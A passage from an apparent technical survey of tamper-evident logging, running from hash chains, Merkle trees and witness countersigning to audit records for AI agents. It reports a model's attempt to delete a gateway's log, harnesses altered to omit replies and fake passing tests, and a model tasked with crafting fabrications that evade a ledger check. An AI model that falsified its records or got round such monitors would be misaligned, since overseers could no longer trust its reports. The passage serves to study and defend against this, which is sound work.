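Kᵢ is the key for entry i, and ⊕ is exclusive-or, which combines two strings of bits. Applying it again with the same string undoes it. The machine overwrites the old running tag with each new entry. To cut off entry 5, the intruder would have to recover T₄, which equals T₅ ⊕ MAC(K₅, e₅). The intruder can read T₅ and e₅ but can't compute the MAC because K₅ is gone.

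When one tag covers the whole log, a single wrong entry out of a million makes the check fail, and the auditor cannot tell which entries are still good. Storing the running tag at intervals would help, but an intruder could then shorten the log to one of those points and present the old tag as the current one. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests Nitro, a Linux logging system that also stores the running tag at intervals but first encrypts it under a value that it derives from the current secret and then discards. The auditor, who knows the starting secret, recomputes the encrypted tags and looks for the last one that matches. If the tag at entry 41,000 matches and the one at 42,000 does not, the entries up to 41,000 that were written before the break-in are intact.

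### The delay before an entry is sealed

All of these methods protect an entry only after the machine has sealed it by computing its tag. Many logging systems put new entries in a queue before sealing them. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Logging to the Danger Zone* that an intruder who gains administrator rights quickly enough can change the record of the break-in while it is still in the queue, and the machine will then seal the false version.

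In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar of Stony Brook University measured how quickly an intruder could shut down a logger that records system calls. These are the requests that programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file. They tried 15 recent attacks that give an ordinary user administrator rights on Linux. The three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds from launch to shutting down the logger.

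Then they measured how long entries remain exposed. Once a second, a script recorded the time and the length of the stored log. They calculated the delay as the difference between each recorded time and the timestamp of the last entry stored by then. With auditd, the standard Linux logger, the delay was 1 to 10 seconds on a busy machine. With eAudit, their own earlier logger, it was about 75 milliseconds on a busy machine but about 7 seconds on an idle one. They discovered the idle delay by accident, when a script failed to start the test workload.

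The cause was the way eAudit collects entries. Each processor core has its own small store, which it empties when it next handles a system call. On a quiet machine, some cores do nothing for long stretches, and their last entries stay in their stores. In the new system, WinSeal, a busy core also empties the other cores' stores in turn. If there are too few system calls for that to work, a background program empties them all every 2 milliseconds. WinSeal then sends the entries to a remote server that accepts new records but does not let the sender change old ones.

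The median delay fell to under 1 millisecond on a busy machine and 3.6 milliseconds on an idle one. The longest delays stayed below 10 milliseconds, so an attack that takes 8 milliseconds could still succeed, and a network failure would lengthen the delays. WinSeal can therefore also seal each entry with a MAC inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, as soon as it creates the entry. Logging without the MACs slowed the test programs by 9.5% on average, compared with 8.4% for eAudit. Adding the MACs raised this to 15%. The tests were demanding, making between about 250,000 and 1.3 million system calls a second. Two earlier systems that seal entries in the kernel, KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, slowed similar workloads by several hundred percent to about 3,000%, largely because they computed one MAC at a time.

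Nitro also seals each entry immediately in the kernel, on the assumption that this takes less time than an intruder needs to gain control. Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so no core has to wait for another. To save work, Nitro may keep sealed entries in memory for about a second before moving them. Mishra and Sekar put Nitro's slowdown at 6%, against 15% for WinSeal with MACs, though the comparison may be rough because Nitro's designers measure processor time, while Mishra and Sekar measure elapsed time. Keeping entries in memory gives an intruder about a thousand times longer to delete them than WinSeal does. The auditor would notice the deletion in both cases, but with WinSeal would usually still have the entries that show how the intruder got in.

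A logger also drops entries when events arrive faster than it can store them. Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests in which QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of the log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. If each key depends on how many entries came before, a single dropped entry makes the verifier use the wrong key for all the rest, so an accident looks like tampering. WinSeal avoids this by storing a number with each entry and choosing the key by that number, so the verifier can see that entry 5,012 is missing and still check 5,013. An attacker could exploit this tolerance by overloading the machine until it drops the incriminating entries, so Mishra and Sekar let administrators decide whether to treat a missing number as a sign of attack. They say Nitro lacks this tolerance, which matters if it loses 2% of its entries under stress.

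### Chained logs for AI agents

An AI agent produces far fewer events than an operating system, so the overhead of sealing hardly matters. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) chain the hashes of an agent's actions and add further protections for outside verifiers. Their recorder takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or about half a second and 5 megabytes for 10,000 tool calls. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. Like Schneier and Kelsey, they make no guarantees about entries written after a break-in.

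However, entries in an agent's log may wait much longer to be sealed than entries on the Linux systems. If the bank seals entries only when they reach storage, an entry stays unprotected while the forwarding program holds it, which may be minutes if storage stops responding.

Kodathala (2026) describes *aiAuthZ*, a gateway between an agent and its tools that writes each log entry before the action takes place. The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent has no password or key for. Before each tool call, it looks up which user sent the latest verified message, checks whether that user may make the call, adds its decision to a hash-chained log, and only then replies to the agent. Deciding and recording took at most 0.03 milliseconds in Kodathala's tests. The log shows what the gateway allowed or refused, which may differ from what the tool then did.

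Each row of the log has a sequence number, the hash of the previous row, a description of the decision, and the row's own hash. The gateway computes the row's own hash with SHA-256 from the other three, after putting the description into a standard format so that the same content always produces the same bytes. A verification function recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break as one of three kinds. If someone edits a decision, the row no longer matches its own hash. If they also update that hash, it no longer matches the copy stored in the next row. If they delete a row, the sequence numbers have a gap.

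aiAuthZ does not use changing keys for this chain. What keeps the agent from rewriting the log is that it cannot reach it, and in one live test the gateway refused a model's attempt to delete the log. The gateway's administrators can reach it, and Kodathala acknowledges that if they rewrote the whole table, only a hash kept outside the system would reveal it. The gateway has a function that returns the latest hash for this purpose, but the operator has to use it.

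The identity checks have a similar weakness. Users authenticate each message with a MAC, and the gateway holds a copy of every user's key, so the bank could forge a message in which a loan officer appears to approve a refusal. Kodathala concedes that the record would not convince an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator. He suggests that users sign messages with their own private keys instead, which would require more key management and add some delay.

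The bank may also have to delete personal data from a chained log, because an applicant asks it to or the retention period ends, but removing the rows would break the chain. aiAuthZ instead includes a hash of the content in the row's hash, not the content itself, so the content can be deleted without breaking the chain.

| Part of the row | Included in the row's hash | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
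| Sequence number | Yes | Kept |
| Hash of the previous row | Yes | Kept |
| Decision | Yes | Kept |
| Hash of the content | Yes | Kept |
| Encrypted content, such as messages and tool results | No | Cleared |

To erase old data, the gateway clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted, and adds a new row recording the redaction. Every value the verifier needs is still there, so the chain still passes verification. Kodathala's software tests cover redaction, edits, and deletions, and all pass.

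Some erased content may still be recoverable, though, because aiAuthZ hashes a user's message without the random number that a commitment would normally include. Someone with the log could therefore confirm a guess at a short message such as "refuse application 4471". Adding a random number, and erasing it together with the content, would prevent this. But the surviving hash is also useful if the applicant has kept her own copy of a message that the bank has erased, because the auditor can hash her copy to check whether it is the message the gateway received.

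## How outsiders check that a log has only one history

An applicant who holds the latest hash of a simple hash chain can check her own entry only by recomputing the chain from that entry to the end. To do that, she needs the text of every later entry, including other people's loan applications. A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes whose single top value, the root, commits to every entry beneath it. If the log uses one, the bank can instead prove that her entry is in the log by sending her a handful of hashes.

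The best-known logs of this kind list website certificates, the files that browsers use to confirm that they have reached the real site. Companies that issue certificates submit them to public logs, and a website's owner can watch those logs for certificates that nobody at the site requested. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify how to build and check the tree and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

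### A tree with eight entries

Suppose the bank's log has eight entries, and entry 6 records that the credit bureau reported debts of $40,000 for the applicant. The harness first hashes each entry to make a leaf:

Lᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, 0x00 is a single byte with the value zero, and ‖ joins two strings. The harness then hashes the leaves in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one hash is left:

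N = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

```
                      root
                /             \
           N1–4                 N5–8
          /    \               /    \
      N1–2      N3–4       N5–6      N7–8
      /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
     L1  L2    L3  L4     L5  L6    L7  L8
```

The data hashed for a leaf starts with a different byte from the data hashed for a higher node. Without those bytes, someone could join L5 and L6 into one string and present it as the text of a log entry, because the string would hash to N5–6.

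The number of entries does not have to be a power of two. The left branch takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the total, so a log of six entries has four on the left and two on the right.

To prove that entry 6 is in the log, the bank sends the applicant the entry's text and three hashes (L5, N7–8 and N1–4). She computes the other hashes she needs, shown here with invented four-character values.

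| Step | What she hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text of entry 6 | L6 = 91c4 |
| 2 | L5 (3be7, from the bank) and L6 | N5–6 = d02a |
| 3 | N5–6 and N7–8 (68f1, from the bank) | N5–8 = 7d5c |
| 4 | N1–4 (e493, from the bank) and N5–8 | Root = 15ab |

If 15ab matches the root she already holds, the log contains entry 6 with exactly this text. The bank cannot make a different text lead to 15ab by picking other values for the three hashes, because it would have to find two inputs with the same hash. This is an inclusion proof. It does not show her the other seven entries. Each entry includes a random number, as in a commitment, which keeps her from guessing entry 5 and checking the guess against L5.

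A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one. Suppose a regulator noted the root on Friday, when the log had six entries and the root was 5f0e. On Monday the log has eight entries and the root is 15ab. The bank sends N1–4, N5–6 and N7–8, and the regulator does two calculations:

- Hashing N1–4 with N5–6 should give Friday's root, 5f0e.
- Hashing N5–6 with N7–8 gives N5–8, and hashing N1–4 with that should give Monday's root, 15ab.

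Both calculations use the same N1–4 and N5–6, which together commit to the first six entries, so those entries have not changed. If the bank had altered entry 3 over the weekend, N1–4 would have a new value, and neither the old value nor the new one would produce both Friday's root and Monday's. The regulator can do this check without seeing the text of any entry.

### How the proofs grow

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the longest inclusion proof, so an inclusion proof for a log of n entries has at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A consistency proof has at most one more. For 80 million entries, log₂ n is a little over 26, so an inclusion proof has at most 27 hashes, which take up 864 bytes at 32 bytes each.

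Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log of 80 million entries by replaying four million entries from their department's servers 20 times. A proof for a randomly chosen entry averaged 3,100 bytes, whereas a hash chain would have required some 40 million hashes, or 800 MB. Their proofs were larger than 864 bytes partly because each node took up 40 bytes, half of them for search labels, and partly because each proof also contained the path to the newest entry, which can double the number of nodes. These two differences bring the total to at most 2,160 bytes. The rest is presumably the entry itself and the file format.

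On a single processor core of that era, the prototype added 1,750 entries a second and spent 83% of its time signing a new root for each one. With the signing done elsewhere, it could add 10,500 entries a second. The tree took up 13.6 GB of disk space, almost as much as the 14.0 GB log.

The search labels help at the display stage, where a dashboard can leave out entries that are in the database. Suppose the bank labels refusals as it logs them. A node in the tree gets the label if anything beneath it has one, and the hashes cover the labels. When an auditor asks for all refusals, the bank returns them with enough of the tree to show that every branch it skipped has no label. The auditor then knows that the results include every labelled refusal, though they would still omit any that the bank didn't label.

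### Two valid logs for two readers

In these examples, the applicant and the regulator already have a root. If the bank gives each reader a root privately, it can give them different roots.

Suppose the credit bureau reported debts of $14,000, but the bank's software recorded $40,000 by mistake. A manager notices after the bank has refused the applicant. He leaves the original log in place for her, since debts of $40,000 explain the refusal. The bureau would object to that figure, so he builds it a second tree in which entry 6 says $14,000. This creates a split view, in which the applicant's root is 15ab and the bureau's is 8e60. Each of them receives a valid inclusion proof, and each will keep receiving valid consistency proofs as long as the manager maintains both trees.

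Crosby and Wallach point out that an inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in *some* log. To detect a split view, readers have to compare roots. If the bank has signed two different roots for a log of eight entries, the signatures prove that it kept two histories. Crosby and Wallach assume that everyone who receives a signed root passes it on to auditors, at least one of whom is honest. But an applicant and a credit bureau may never be in contact, and neither has reason to suspect that another root exists. Laurie and colleagues leave the problem unsolved, writing that readers of a certificate log must treat it as a trusted third party because a dishonest operator could show different people different versions.

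### Why countersigning limits a split view

A witness is an outside party that checks and countersigns the state of a log. For each log, it needs to store only the last root it signed. To get a new root signed, the bank has to send a consistency proof from that stored root. The witness checks the proof, signs the new root and stores it in place of the old one. A witness that has signed 15ab will refuse to sign 8e60, or any later root of the bureau's tree, because no consistency proof connects 15ab to those roots.

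Readers then accept a root only if at least k of the n witnesses have signed it. To maintain a split view, the bank needs k signatures on the applicant's root and k on the bureau's, or 2k in total. If each witness signed only one root, there would be at most n signatures, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does.

With five witnesses and a threshold of four, the bank needs eight signatures to get two conflicting roots accepted, so at least three witnesses must sign both. The bank would have to corrupt three witnesses or steal their keys. A higher threshold makes a split view harder but leaves the log more exposed to outages.

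| Signatures required, out of 5 | Witnesses that must sign both roots | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

A bare majority is therefore a weak rule, because with any odd number of witnesses, even 15, one dishonest witness is enough to allow a split view. Suppose k of the n witnesses must sign. To withstand f bad witnesses, whether they collude with the bank or refuse to sign, k must be at most n − f, and 2k − n must be more than f. Both conditions can be met only if n is at least 3f + 1, so withstanding one bad witness takes at least four witnesses in total, and withstanding two takes at least seven.

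In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda adds witnesses to a service that looks up people's encryption keys by email address. This took 43 new lines of code, and collecting the signatures delays each new root by less than a second. The witnesses are cheap enough to run that volunteers offer them for free. The service requires signatures from two of three witnesses, so one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. One of the three belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the service. Geomys could therefore maintain a split view alone, by showing each of the other two witnesses a different tree and signing both trees itself. This hardly matters in a tutorial, but a bank that did the same would gain little credibility from its witnesses.

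Valsorda also discusses a rule of three signatures out of ten, which keeps a service running through many outages. Under this rule, two groups of three honest witnesses could sign conflicting roots without knowing it. The remedy is to require at least eight signatures on any root shown to the people who monitor the log. Since three and eight add up to eleven, at least one of the ten witnesses must have signed both the reader's root and the monitor's.

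A bank could also show a reader an old root that lacks the latest entries. The root is genuine and consistent with the current log, so the witnesses' signatures are valid. If the witnesses date their signatures, a reader who checks the dates will notice that the root is old.

The formula treats each witness as independent. Sigsum, an open-source project for transparency logs, published a standard rule that relies on three witnesses run by three companies, but all three companies have the same parent, as Rudberg (2026) acknowledges in *Named policies for Sigsum*. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 dedicated witness devices that custodians around the world look after, but a single team, TrustFabric, operates and vouches for the network. A bank might do better to ask its regulator, the credit bureau, a consumer group, a university and its outside auditor to run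 one witness each.

Witnesses do not check what the entries say. All five would countersign a log in which the applicant's debts are wrong.

### Other places to put a root

Anchoring means placing a root where the operator cannot change it later. Apart from witnesses, the usual places are a timestamping service, write-once storage and a public blockchain. The reader has to trust a different party in each case.

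| Where the root goes | What the reader has to trust | Does it prevent a split view? |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | That fewer than 2k − n of them will sign conflicting roots | Yes |
| Timestamping service | The service's clock and its signing key | No |
| Write-once storage | Whoever controls the storage | Only if all readers consult the same store |
| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and does not rewrite its past | Only if all readers know which account publishes the roots |

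A timestamping service signs a hash together with the current time. If the bank has its root stamped every night, it cannot invent a new history after a complaint and pass it off as an old one. But the service does not compare one root with another, so the bank could have both 15ab and 8e60 stamped on the same night.

Write-once storage accepts new data but blocks changes to old data, usually for a fixed period. It protects the log well against a clerk or an intruder. But if the bank owns the device, it can replace it or keep a second one for a different reader. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, where the reader works for the operator.

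A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under shared rules, so no single party can rewrite it. Everyone who consults it sees the same list of roots. The bank could still publish root 15ab from one account and root 8e60 from another, then tell the applicant about only the first account and the bureau about only the second. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to announce in advance which account and on-chain program it will treat as official. If that account later publishes a conflicting root for the same period, the earlier root stands and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

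### What the operator can rewrite between anchors

An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the operator made it. If the bank's agents write 200 entries a minute and the bank anchors a root every ten minutes, 2,000 entries are unprotected just before each anchor. Someone at the bank could rewrite all of them and rebuild that part of the tree. The next root would match the false version, so an outsider would still see an unbroken series of valid roots.

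More frequent anchors shrink this gap. Collecting witness signatures once a second, as Valsorda's service can, would leave the bank with only a few unprotected entries at a time. On a blockchain, each anchor costs money. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the fee by measuring how much computation an anchor used on a test network and applying assumed prices. An anchor cost about $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, an anchor every ten minutes would cost the bank about $362,000 a year on Ethereum or $120 on the cheaper network.

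The operator also decides when to anchor, so it could withhold a root while it alters the entries. Someone outside has to notice that the anchor is late. An outage of the anchoring service looks the same from outside and leaves the same gap between anchors, which grows until the service returns.

Receipts can protect an entry before it is anchored. When a certificate log accepts a certificate, it immediately returns a signed, dated receipt. Anyone with the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and Laurie and colleagues treat a failure to supply one as evidence that the log is malfunctioning. If the bank gave the credit bureau a signed receipt for entry 6 as soon as it logged the figure, the bank could not change that entry without risking detection, even within the ten minutes. Entries for which no outsider has a receipt would remain unprotected during that time.

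### Three designs for AI agents

Designers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a verifiable record of everything AI agents do on their own computers. Zhang's open-source program, PunkGo, sits between the agents and the log. It checks whether an agent may take an action, holds some actions until a person approves them, and adds each accepted action to a Merkle tree built as in Certificate Transparency. The agent carries out the action itself and reports the result, so the log contains what the agent reported, which may differ from what happened.

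Recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second. With 10,000 entries in the log, an inclusion proof had 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Producing the proof took 19 milliseconds, because the program loads every hash in the tree before it selects the 14. For the same reason, adding entries gets slower as the log grows, and Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 entries. In another test, Zhang bypassed the program and changed the third of five entries in the database. The inclusion proof for that entry then failed against the original root, as it should.

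PunkGo does not yet send its roots anywhere. Anyone with administrator rights on the computer can stop the program, change the database and build a new tree, and Zhang states that the design does not cover this. PunkGo protects the owner against the agents, but the owner usually has those rights and so cannot prove much to anyone else. PunkGo already exports signed roots in a format that existing witness software uses, so adding witnesses should not require a redesign.

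Agent Flight Recorder, whose cost per entry was modest, does send its roots outside. It groups entries into batches, typically of 100, and builds a separate Merkle tree for each batch. It then links the batches in a chain:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root of batch t, and Rₜ is the 32-byte value the recorder publishes on the blockchain. If the operator deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer fits the one before it. The operator keeps the entries and can encrypt each under its own key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand then receives only three keys.

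Bindschaedler and colleagues tested which layer detects which kind of tampering, by making changes at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With blockchain anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Split view | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Nothing inside the log exposed a split view, since both versions were valid. The anchors exposed it because the tester compared the second version with roots the recorder had already published for the first. These single runs on artificial data show that the method works as designed, but not how often a real auditor would make the comparison. Signing an anchor at the end of a batch took up to about 30 milliseconds, and a working system could do this in the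 background.

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes a similar record for human approvals, tool calls and messages between agents. The paper presents a design but no working system or measurements. An organisation would anchor important events, such as an approval or a data transfer, individually and immediately, and group routine messages into batches. In an example with a security team, the organisation anchors six items, from the first finding through the human approval to the state of the system after the repair.

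Much of the paper concerns problems that an anchor does not solve. Programs that hash the same approval must first convert it to one standard format, as aiAuthZ does with its entries. A blockchain may record anchors in a different order from the events, for example because one agent's transaction took longer to go through. If an auditor needs to know whether the approval came before the action, the log itself must be a numbered hash chain. Like a seal, an anchor does not help if a compromised program replaces a message before hashing it.

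### Does a blockchain add anything?

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only one of these options that doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. A blockchain anchor is therefore more likely to satisfy a reader nobody expected. With witnesses, the bank chooses a list before it writes the log. If a foreign court or a newly founded patients' group examines the log five years later and considers all five witnesses too close to the bank, the bank can't go back and collect other signatures for the old roots.

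This advantage is limited, because such a reader still has to rely on an announcement the bank made at the time to learn which account was its official one. If only some readers saw that announcement, a split view would be possible again. The reader also needs the entries and their proofs, which are not on the blockchain. If the bank has lost them, the anchor shows only that some log existed.

A second argument is that a blockchain anchor survives if the log's operator collapses. Witness signatures can survive too, as small files that anyone can check offline with the witnesses' public keys, even after the witnesses have shut down. But someone has to have kept a copy of the signatures, whereas the blockchain's network keeps the copy of an anchor.

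Witnesses check that each new root extends the last one before they sign it, so a reader never receives a properly countersigned root from a rewritten log unless enough witnesses have cheated. The blockchain program in Agent Flight Recorder, which is about 30 lines long, does not make this check and stores whatever root the account sends. Readers have to check afterwards that the published values are consistent, and a rewritten history goes undetected until someone does.

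Brömme says that timestamping services or transparency logs could support the same kind of record as a blockchain, under different trust assumptions. Nobody has yet compared these options in practice for AI agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested no alternative to the blockchain and leave that to future work. Their evidence therefore shows that anchoring outside the log exposes split views, but not that the anchor has to be on a blockchain.

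When a log's likely readers are known, as with a bank, its regulator and a credit bureau, they can run witnesses themselves, and a blockchain adds little. A blockchain is more useful when the readers are strangers, or when the only available witnesses belong to one company or depend on one team, as some public witnesses do. An operator can also combine the two, for example by collecting witness signatures every few seconds and anchoring one root a day on a blockchain. The daily anchoring costs about 84 cents a year on the cheaper network.

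## Why an intact log can still be incomplete, and how a second record helps

Suppose the bank chains every log entry, has five witnesses countersign each root and publishes one root a day on a blockchain. If the harness never logs one of the agent's two credit requests, all these checks still pass, because they cover only the entries the harness wrote. They also pass if the harness writes an entry that is false from the start.

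Dai and colleagues showed this with aider, a programming harness. They added a hash chain to aider's record and changed aider's code so that it would falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a passage, which the model had never written, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

The newest entries can also disappear by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a gateway that decides whether an agent may make a tool call and logs each decision in a hash chain. In one test, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the gateway had already sent out. Every chain still passed verification, because losing the newest entries only made it shorter.

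### Two limits on what a sealed log can prove

Zhao uses the lemma on histories that leave identical records to derive two formal results about missing events. They apply when the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) can leave actions out of its own records but cannot alter records kept by independent writers, such as a mail gateway.

The coverage corollary applies to claims that every action of some kind followed a policy. If, in every history, the agent could have taken one more action that broke the policy without changing the independent records, a sound decision rule can never return "supported". Suppose the claim is true in one history, and a second history differs only by one unapproved email, which the agent leaves out of its log and no independent writer records. The claim is false in the second history, but the auditor has the same records in both, so the verdict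 has to be "undecidable" in both.

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the agent's log do not change this result (the completeness corollary). The unapproved email was never in the log, so it did not affect the hashes or the roots that the witnesses signed, and every check passes in both histories.

If every email must pass through a gateway, the gateway's log would show the extra email. But Zhao notes that the corollaries give only necessary conditions. For example, if the agent can bypass the gateway, the gateway's log may be incomplete too.

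### What agent frameworks keep

Developers of agent software rarely provide an independent record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 open-source agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. Thirteen kept no append-only log. The other three kept one, but the framework itself writes it, and in one case the framework also computes a checksum for it.

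A language model examined the source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. Human annotators checked some of the study's other verdicts but not these. The sample leaves out products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code.

An intact log can omit tool calls that the model made. In 28 runs with SWE-agent, the harness that rejects replies with several tool calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, and 37 (9%) are missing from the saved records of 19 runs. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because the model sent several at once, and 14 because they contained an argument it does not accept. The other two are unexplained. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and 31 of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

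A crash can also leave a log incomplete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that creates a support ticket just before its program crashes. The ticket exists, but a transcript rebuilt after the restart may omit the call that created it or show the request without a response.

### How much a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false record by reading it closely. They used five harnesses, each of which attempted 14 programming tasks twice, making 140 runs. Three language models from different companies read the records one at a time. Each model had to name the fault in the code that the agent was dealing with and judge whether anyone had altered the record, quoting the passages it relied on. To test the second judgement, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, reworded or invented one entry in each copy. Human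 volunteers answered the same two questions, and the table gives their majority verdicts.

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records clearly helped the models name the fault, since no model named it in more than 17% of runs from the final code alone. But the models were poor at detecting alterations. At these rates, if 100 of an auditor's 1,000 records were altered, Claude would flag about 49 altered records and 47 clean ones. Gemini would flag about 85 altered records and 375 clean ones, so fewer than one in five of its flags would be correct.

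Clumsier tampering would be easier to spot. The researchers refined their alterations until Claude could no longer reliably identify the altered copy when shown both versions. DeepSeek still identified it in 61% of pairs.

The models also overstated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude put the share at 87% of the passages it quoted, but a mechanical check put it at 69%. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Even the lower figures overstate how much of the evidence was independent, because they include tool output that the harness itself had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the quoted passages came from material written outside the harness.

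Missing entries were particularly hard to notice. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 faithful ones. The invented passage about successful tests was easier to catch, and Claude flagged all 14 cases. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude had quoted the passage every time as the agent's own report.

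### Comparing two records

A second writer is a recorder outside the audited party's control that independently records the same events. Suppose every request the bank's agent sends, and every reply it receives, passes through a gateway that the harness can neither bypass nor edit. An auditor can then check the gateway's record and the harness's record against each other.

| Event | Gateway's ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
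|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the applicant's credit file | Present | Present | Match |
| Request for her husband's credit file | Present | Missing | Omitted |
| Request to her employer to confirm her income | Missing | Present | Fabricated |
| Risk of default from the scoring model | 21% | 31% | Rewritten |
| Refusal letter | Present | Present | Match |

Checking each ledger entry against the record reveals the request for the husband's file, which the harness left out of the record. The reverse check reveals the invented request to the employer, which appears only in the record. Either check reveals the rewritten figure, which is 21% in the ledger and 31% in the record.

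These findings apply only to events that both records should contain. If a loan officer approves a refusal by clicking a button in the harness's interface, the click doesn't pass through the gateway, so its absence from the ledger doesn't suggest that the click was fabricated.

An entry may also cover less than it appears to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a company that recorded hashes of the content at 3,413 public addresses. For 82 of them, the program may have read only part of the content, in most cases because it stopped at its limit of about 8 megabytes. A hash of the first 8 megabytes can be correct, signed and countersigned, but it proves nothing about the rest. The paper therefore recommends that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it excluded.

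An auditor should compare content and not just size. In the same company's data, 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between two readings kept the same length.

### Tests of a second writer

Every harness must call a model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues placed recorders at both points. A proxy logs each request to the model and each reply, while another program logs process starts and file changes. Both write to a hash-chained ledger that the harness cannot edit. One mechanical check looks for omissions and another for fabrications and rewrites. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format.

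The checks caught all 28 falsehoods that aider's own hash chain had missed. In harder tests, the checks were run on one record at a time, without access to the original version.

| Runs | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged as fabricated or rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

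The first row is the best evidence because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs. The check for omissions also raised findings on 15 of those 84 clean records, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped the calls. The second row used the same rules, but the 52 includes five omissions that the planned scoring script missed because it could not properly read one harness's database export.

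The last row is weaker. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never goes to the model, so the check for fabrications needs a list of exemptions. The researchers extended this list after reading some of the DeepSeek records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the check flags 37 of the 115 clean records.

A check that raises few false alarms might be too lax. To test this, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged all 199.

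They also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add a fabrication that would pass. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the record, and all of them passed because the check tested only whether the sentence was in the ledger. A stricter version allows each ledger entry to be used only once, apart from tool outputs that a harness may store twice. It caught all 50 attempts in a second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

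Dai and colleagues had registered 59 predictions for these later experiments, of which 45 held as written, 11 failed, one held in part and two depended on a prediction that failed. For example, they had expected the checks to report at least 90% of the rewrites in one harness's records, but the checks reported 5 of 7. The tests involved one operator and programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so they do not show how the method would perform on an agent that runs for weeks.

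### What a second writer misses

Two alterations escaped detection in the first set of GPT-5.5 runs. One of them changed a failed test into a passed one in the last tool output of the run. That output never goes back to the model, so the proxy had no copy to compare it with. The other recorder stores the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit code can expose a false pass but not other changes to the text.

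The exit code is also useful when a harness gives false results to both the model and the auditor. In a separate experiment, the researchers' code changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the record, so the proxy recorded the false results too. The exit codes exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 unaltered runs. A second writer that recorded only the model's traffic would have missed the change.

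The ledger doesn't record actions that bypass the proxy. Dai and colleagues prevented such actions in the GPT-5.5 runs by confining each harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. The bank would have to confine its agent just as strictly, which would be much harder if the agent had broad access to the bank's servers.

Even if the two records match perfectly, their content can be false, because the gateway and the harness would both record an incorrect credit bureau file exactly as received.

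### If the second writer colludes

A second record adds little protection if the same party controls both. If the bank's IT department runs the gateway, a manager with authority over both teams could have an entry removed from both records, and comparing them would not reveal the removal. Zhao's model and Dai and colleagues' main tests both exclude this possibility by assumption.

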